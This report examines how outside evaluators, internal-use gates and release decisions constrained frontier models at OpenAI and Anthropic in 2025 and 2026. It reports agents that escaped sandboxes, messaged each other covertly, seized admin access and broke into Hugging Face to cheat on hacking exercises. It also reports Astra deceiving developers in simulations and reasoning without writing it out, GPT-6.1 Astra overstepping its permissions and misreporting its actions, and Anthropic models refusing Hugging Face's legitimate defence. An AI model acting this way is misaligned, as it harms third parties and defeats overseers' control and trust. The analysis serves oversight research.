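These cases may not be typical, because companies often don't disclose how long outside evaluators had. Still, the evaluators in every case had fewer than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind.

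UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how long different kinds of testing took the institute. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual elicitation and expert red teaming took one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments took several weeks. The institute wrote this early in its history and may work faster now, but an evaluator with three days probably can't do much more than run tests it has already built.

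Short testing periods limit elicitation most, because testers need time to connect a new model to their tools, fix whatever breaks, try different instructions, complete long runs and read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. Astra's attack on a browser in OpenAI's own expert test took 41 hours in all, more than half of the three days Apollo had.

Apollo's results show that a rushed test can establish little. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat this and other low rates as substantial evidence, despite the large apparent improvement. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long, and Anthropic released the model without one.

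A short window also leaves the company little time to act on what evaluators find. According to miclchen's list, METR stopped testing OpenAI's o1-preview three days before its launch in September 2024, and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. A company might be able to tighten a filter or restrict access in that time, but it would probably have to postpone the launch if the model needed more training.

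### SecureBio's tests of Astra

In SecureBio's best-known test, a model troubleshoots virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists scored 22.1% on average.

Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen. OpenAI got 55.78% when it ran the same questions, or about 60% if refused questions are left out, as SecureBio does. SecureBio's and OpenAI's results are close for a test of 322 questions, so OpenAI does not appear to have understated Astra's ability on this test.

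SecureBio's other tests showed less progress. Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on another biology test, called WCB (61.6% against 67.6%). The helpful-only version of Astra gave one full-marks answer on evading DNA-order screening, but its score on that test was almost the same as that of Sol's helpful-only version (0.728 against 0.726). Someone who saw only the virology score or only the full-marks answer would probably overestimate how much Astra had improved.

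SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The results of OpenAI's own biology tests were much more favourable. Even without classifiers, OpenAI rated Astra's responses as safe for 99.8% of the most severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses). The figures are not directly comparable, because SecureBio and OpenAI used different requests and scored the answers differently. When testing Sol, SecureBio had also noted that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary a lot in how risky they are. But the gap shows why it helps to have an outsider decide what a model should refuse, since a company that tests a model only against its own policy can't learn that the policy is too permissive.

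### UK AISI's tests of Astra

UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra sometimes attacked the simulated outsiders, but far less often when its instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

The details of the attacks are more worrying than their frequency. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. In runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, it always considered what the exercise allowed but often went beyond it. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies, including some it had recognised as automated.

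Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only when this suspicion was correct, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the system card and released the model.

The results of the institute's other behaviour test were more reassuring. Astra worked as an AI safety researcher in a simulated company, where it never sabotaged the research and very rarely refused to help.

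UK AISI then looked at whether people could monitor Astra through its written reasoning. It gave the model competition mathematics problems and made it answer without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated that the problems Astra could solve about half the time were 30.9 minutes long, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could do more complicated things without writing out its reasoning, or could write misleading reasoning.

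UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time to study monitoring on longer tasks. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. But OpenAI's own tests had found a similar decline. It released Astra anyway, reasoning that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

### Reviewing the company's argument

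An outside evaluator can check the argument a company makes from its evidence instead of testing the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic had considered eight ways this might happen, for example if the model secretly did poor safety research, corrupted the training data of later models, or escaped and operated independently.

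METR received the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR could also draw on its own measurements of the model, which it had not made for this review.

METR agreed with the report's main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about one of the report's central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and METR knew of smaller kinds of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring what the models could do, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and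 five in which Opus 4.5 did, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR's other main objection concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of the 16 thought it could. But three had first said that this was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended tests that could set a firmer upper limit on the model's abilities.

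No test of the model would have revealed this problem with the survey. But a reviewer has to trust much of what the company provides. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other results.

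The review led Anthropic to improve the report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. But the review could not have affected the release, because METR began it on 11 February, six days after Anthropic launched the model. METR counted the weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence, and said it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the company

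Evaluators who work inside a company can avoid some of these problems. They can watch a model during training and internal use, and don't have to wait for a nearly finished version.

METR had already tried a limited form of this. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

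Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

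The rules on publication have become more favourable to METR. For the February review, a non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information and veto publication, though METR only had to reword one minor point. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new arrangement Anthropic can still require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

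Anthropic used that remaining power to heavily redact METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the removed material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### The dispute over independence

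Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

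An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not meant to claim that it audits companies or provides "meaningful oversight". METR's finances have improved since then. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help with staffing.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. Its February review criticised the company's reasoning in detail, and in November it publicly questioned whether Anthropic was still below its automated-research threshold. But personal ties can influence which questions an evaluator asks, and readers can't judge that from its published criticisms. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid losing it.

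Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of violations but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not disclosed the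 specific violations.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He responded that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say Wang had been given access to the email account for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators. They urge the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's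 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three allegedly mishandled. OpenAI has good reason to control secrets that might help attackers or competitors. But if employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably tell it less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI had not cut METR off completely. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. That work may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is only weak evidence that METR still had access afterwards.

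None of these evaluators can block a release under the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have described. They can warn the company, publish their disagreement as far as their agreements allow, or decline to give an assessment. A veto would require more certainty than current tests can provide, and UK AISI wrote in its early account that the science was too immature for evaluators to certify a model as safe. In November, Amodei proposed including outside testing and embedded evaluators in AI legislation. A legal right of access would at least prevent a company from removing an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

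## Deciding on use inside the company

Outside evaluators usually get a model shortly before its public launch. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks, sometimes with access to code and computer systems that no customer would get. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

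### The case for an earlier gate

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could use the model for their own ends, and AI agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but METR wanted AI developers to start earlier. They would forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. METR still thought that testing before release was probably necessary.

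Requiring approval for internal use does little to prevent theft, because the weights exist whether or not anyone is using the model. The developer has to secure them before training ends. The risks of misuse by staff and misbehaviour by agents depend more on how many people can use the model and how many systems it can access, and the developer can limit both when it approves internal use.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies increasingly use their best models to do AI research, so a model that secretly pursued its own goals could influence its successors. They also expected companies to keep more models internal, possibly without ever releasing them, because a company that automates its research gains an advantage it may not want to share. Checks required only before public release would never apply to those models.

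Stix and colleagues recommended that developers test models for such scheming before using them internally, and limit which employees can use them and for what. They also recommended that a dedicated board and a separate team supervise internal use. Before that use begins, developers should write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. They should also plan with governments for emergencies.

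One argument against strict requirements for internal use is that internal use is a good test, because the developer can watch a small group of known users closely. Real work also turns up problems that test designers did not think of. Strict requirements can also slow down safety researchers, who need access to the newest models to study them.

This reply works only if the company monitors internal use. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked several developers how they handled internal use. One had no formal risk-management requirements for it, while another applied the same requirements as for public release. One said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad internal use. OpenAI pointed to its framework's safeguards for Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the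 update.

### The review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic first made internal use of a model depend on a review in February 2026, when it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos Preview. A day is long enough to find common faults, but not rare ones or ones that take a long time to appear. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need to run about 30,000 tasks without seeing it. They might run that many short tasks in a day, but some agent tasks take longer than a day.

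By April, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also hidden what they were doing. Staff had been using an early version for weeks, so the review may have allowed internal use of a model that behaved worse than the finished one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic did not think the behaviour implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm, and it listed internal monitoring and security controls among its protections.

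METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the same kind of risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing about it. This was a judgement about what agents could do, not a report that METR had caught any doing it.

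### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI later used to test Astra. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

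The trouble had begun during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
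| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and explored the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
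| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | Staff began stopping the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the public |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

The agents were trying to cheat on the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise, and that they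 then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. This later work gained them nothing, because they were trying to satisfy a check they had read about online that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

The prototype was still being tested and was never going to be released, so a gate before general staff use or public release would not have prevented this incident. Developers use tests to decide whether a model may pass such gates, but in this case running the test was the dangerous step. The sandbox and monitoring therefore have to be ready before the first test begins.

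OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that employees used, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the programs using lessons from the incident. Better alerts alone would not have been enough, because on 27 June people received a warning, traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue.

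OpenAI could stop a model when it recognised the danger. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI described this case a day before it disclosed the separate Hugging Face breach.

### The gate OpenAI built

OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

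After the incident, OpenAI introduced the alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, and the restricted period before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all work in which Astra used tools. It suspended any work that did not comply with the new safeguards until the teams responsible fixed it. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards at this stage, but OpenAI chose this particular procedure.

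Suspension gives teams a strong reason to comply, and a rule that covers all tool use is harder to evade than one that covers only selected projects. But in its account, OpenAI did not state which result would have blocked Astra or how long the restricted period lasted, so readers can't tell how demanding the procedure was.

OpenAI also plans to test the alignment of models it never releases, including "teachers" that produce training material for other models. This addresses the worry about successors that Stix and colleagues raised. The company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, the decision that went wrong in June.

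OpenAI reported that the changes caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the delay fell on making models more capable, because OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work. Locking away the prototype may have been a clearer loss for safety research. A reader who commented on the outside investigators' post saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's own researchers away from the prototype permanently. The objection is reasonable, because researchers rarely get to study a model that has misbehaved so seriously outside an artificial experiment. They could study this one in a sealed environment with tight limits on access.

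### Model 2

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a model much like those Stix and colleagues had predicted. In its August risk report, the company described an internal model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

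In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal tasks. If so, general benchmarks would understate how much it could speed up the company's own research.

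In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic treats risk as the product of three quantities: the probability that a model is misaligned in some way, the expected harm if it is, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. It applies this formula to misalignment it already knows about, to unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and to unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Because the quantities are multiplied, a very small value for one can keep the risk low even if the others are large. But Anthropic cannot directly measure any of them for misalignment it has not found.

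Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, for instance by planning something complicated without writing it down in their reasoning. It acknowledges that many of the other claims in its argument would fail if this one were wrong.

Taken at face value, the claims implied a "very low" risk, the same rating as in the previous report. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain, and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The models' behaviour in those incidents made it harder to rely on reassuring test results. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Under Anthropic's policy, the higher rating did not automatically restrict the model's use.

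Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" but disputes several steps in the reasoning. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe and concluded that its list was sufficient. He replies that ruling out eight known routes does not rule out others, and that the list focuses on intentional harm, whereas he argues that most of the harm at OpenAI was a by-product of agents trying to finish a task. He also questions the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from undetected misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, because if Anthropic had missed something so widespread, it probably would not have protected itself against it.

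Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to review old records. Its risk report also disclosed that, in one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. Mowshowitz still considers properly monitored pilot use inside the company valuable evidence, and he credits Anthropic for disclosing problems it could have kept quiet.

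For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure. It doesn't show that any contractor misused the models, but contractors are easy to overlook in a system that separates staff from the public.

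### The delays of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. His statement doesn't name the model, give the length of the delay, or make clear whether a bad test result caused it. It is still evidence that an internal check can delay a model at Anthropic, which the 24-hour review of February had not shown.

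Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the models' alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Preventing theft requires a check at this stage, before there are any weights to steal.

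Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to keep a flawed model from helping to build its successor. Safety researchers would not have to wait, according to Lotz. Two weeks is much longer than 24 hours, but it is still short for finding rare faults. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the period might grow longer. He wants Congress to require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally.

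### Gaps in the law

Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European Union's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. It found that it is often unclear which internal models the rules cover. Rules built around a product launch are also a poor fit for models that a company keeps changing, and regulators depend on companies to tell them what exists.

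The European rules appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempt only those developed and used solely for scientific research. Model 2 also did ordinary coding, so a similar model would probably not qualify for the exemption. But a company has to submit the detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework.

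The California and New York laws mention internal use but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. Companies must send regulators confidential summaries every quarter, without the underlying test data. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require an update between summaries. Agents at OpenAI went from their first message to a publicly disclosed break-in within ten weeks, which is less than a quarter. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents within days, but companies can only report the incidents they notice.

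The federal bill would have let regulators request code, data and weights, but they could have enforced it only after a company released a model externally. They would also have needed to know which company to ask.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose one format for internal-use reports that would satisfy the European, Californian and New York rules. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. The company could usually limit the report to its most capable or riskiest model, and would send information about threats from its own staff mainly to regulators, in confidence. Tying reports to new models would be better than waiting for the end of a quarter. But the company would still decide what counts as substantially more capable and write the report itself.

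### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have the most independent evidence when an incident reaches systems outside the company. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the June takeover of its internal service this way, and the public knows about it because OpenAI published an account.

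Readers can check whether a company's published argument is consistent, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's, but not whether Anthropic has other models like Model 2, how much access its agents have, or whether every team at OpenAI complies with the gate. An evaluator needs access to internal models and records to answer those questions. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes that developers help it investigate whether training might be hiding worse misalignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research.

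The investigation at OpenAI shows how limited such access can be. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at the company's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, and so spent little time on the warnings of May and June. OpenAI could redact their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but one commenter on their post argued that OpenAI's power to redact meant the report could not count as independent. The investigators' statement is a reason to trust their account of those days in July, but an independent root-cause investigation of the kind METR has called for would still have to examine why staff allowed the tests to continue in June.

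## Public release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Public release decisions leave more evidence than internal use decisions, because anyone can see whether a model goes on sale. The table lists six release decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made or disclosed between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Model | Date | Finding | Decision | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Release | Public, with new filters and tighter security for the weights |
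| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | No general release | Selected partners working on cyber defence |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Stronger safeguards against hacking were ready | Release | Public, with those safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and later confirmed it | Delay, then release | Public, with full hacking functions only for vetted testers |
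| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions and reporting honestly | Cancellation | None |
| New Anthropic models, not named | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | Filters against misuse were below the standard Anthropic wanted | Pause | No general release until the filters improve |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had been able to show that every model before Opus 4 was too weak to reach its weapons threshold. In one trial, participants with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it.

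Anthropic released the model with the protections that its policy then required for models beyond the threshold. Classifiers scanned requests and answers for help with these weapons, and new controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. On the same day, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without the extra protections, because tests had ruled out the danger. The same executives made both decisions and faced the same competitors, so the difference in treatment is good evidence that the test results mattered.

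Opus 4 met a real standard, but Anthropic had relaxed the security requirement for this level about a week before the launch. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, pointed out the change at the time. The company no longer had to be able to stop thefts by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights.

The filters probably lost Anthropic some business. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei claimed biologists joke about how strict the biological safeguards are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Amodei also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, though outsiders can't tell how serious those attempts were.

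### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It released the public version in June. Anthropic's Dianne Penn called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and that by holding them back until June it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model's hacking ability probably caused only part of this four-month delay, because Anthropic would have spent part of February and March testing any new model. The roughly two months between April and June are a better estimate.

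Anthropic was several months ahead and could hold Mythos back without falling behind, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were already selling an equally good model. Competition also limited the benefit of the delay. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic said China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The partners therefore had about six months with Mythos before a similar tool was available elsewhere.

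### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing Astra over hacking. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

It isn't clear how many weeks of the delay were due to Astra's test results. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who explained the delay by saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The company had stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, so some of the delay would have happened even if Astra had shown little hacking ability in tests.

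OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking functions to testers including the US government and companies in its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. It declined to name the companies. It planned to watch how the model performed with this group, then widen access through the Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that Astra could help defenders with less potential for misuse.

These terms also suited OpenAI's business. Forlini reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and organisations that protect important infrastructure are obvious buyers. OpenAI's safety reason may still be sincere, but the restriction is weaker evidence of restraint because it leaves the company's best customers with access.

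Everyone else got a more cautious model, but caution can also cause harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused to help. Hugging Face said it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. A developer that counts only the dangerous requests its model refuses will miss cases like this, where the model refuses a legitimate request.

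### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

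*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The two faults are worse together, because if a model oversteps and then lies about it, the user may never learn of the damage.

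OpenAI disclosed little about how bad the results were. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that the company had not publicly defined what it meant by staying in scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

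OpenAI based its explanation on a comparison with the previous model, which had similar faults and stayed on sale. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Robert Kirk, who leads UK AISI's alignment red team, said that in the institute's simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked even some targets it had stated were real. If OpenAI's rule is that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, the rule keeps behavior from getting worse but can't show that the last model was safe enough.

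Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt for a supposedly too-powerful product. He thought many people working on AI sincerely fear it, and pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The cancellation also came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so the cancellation probably did it some harm, but less than it would have done to a company with nothing else to sell.

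OpenAI cancelled one version of GPT-6 but said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause.

### The three decisions of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed three separate decisions, two of which concern internal work.

| Decision | Reason given | When it ends |
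|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that block misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model | Anthropic wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

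Some press accounts confused the training delay with the decisions about release and staff use. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a paused release, but its details are those of the training delay. Johnson says the six weeks also applied to the release and the limit on staff use. The Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), correctly applies the six weeks only to training.

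Anthropic could end the release pause as soon as it is satisfied with its classifiers, and the affected models were close enough to launch that the pause delayed some launches. But Anthropic would still have to train and test the model whose pretraining slipped to January before releasing it.

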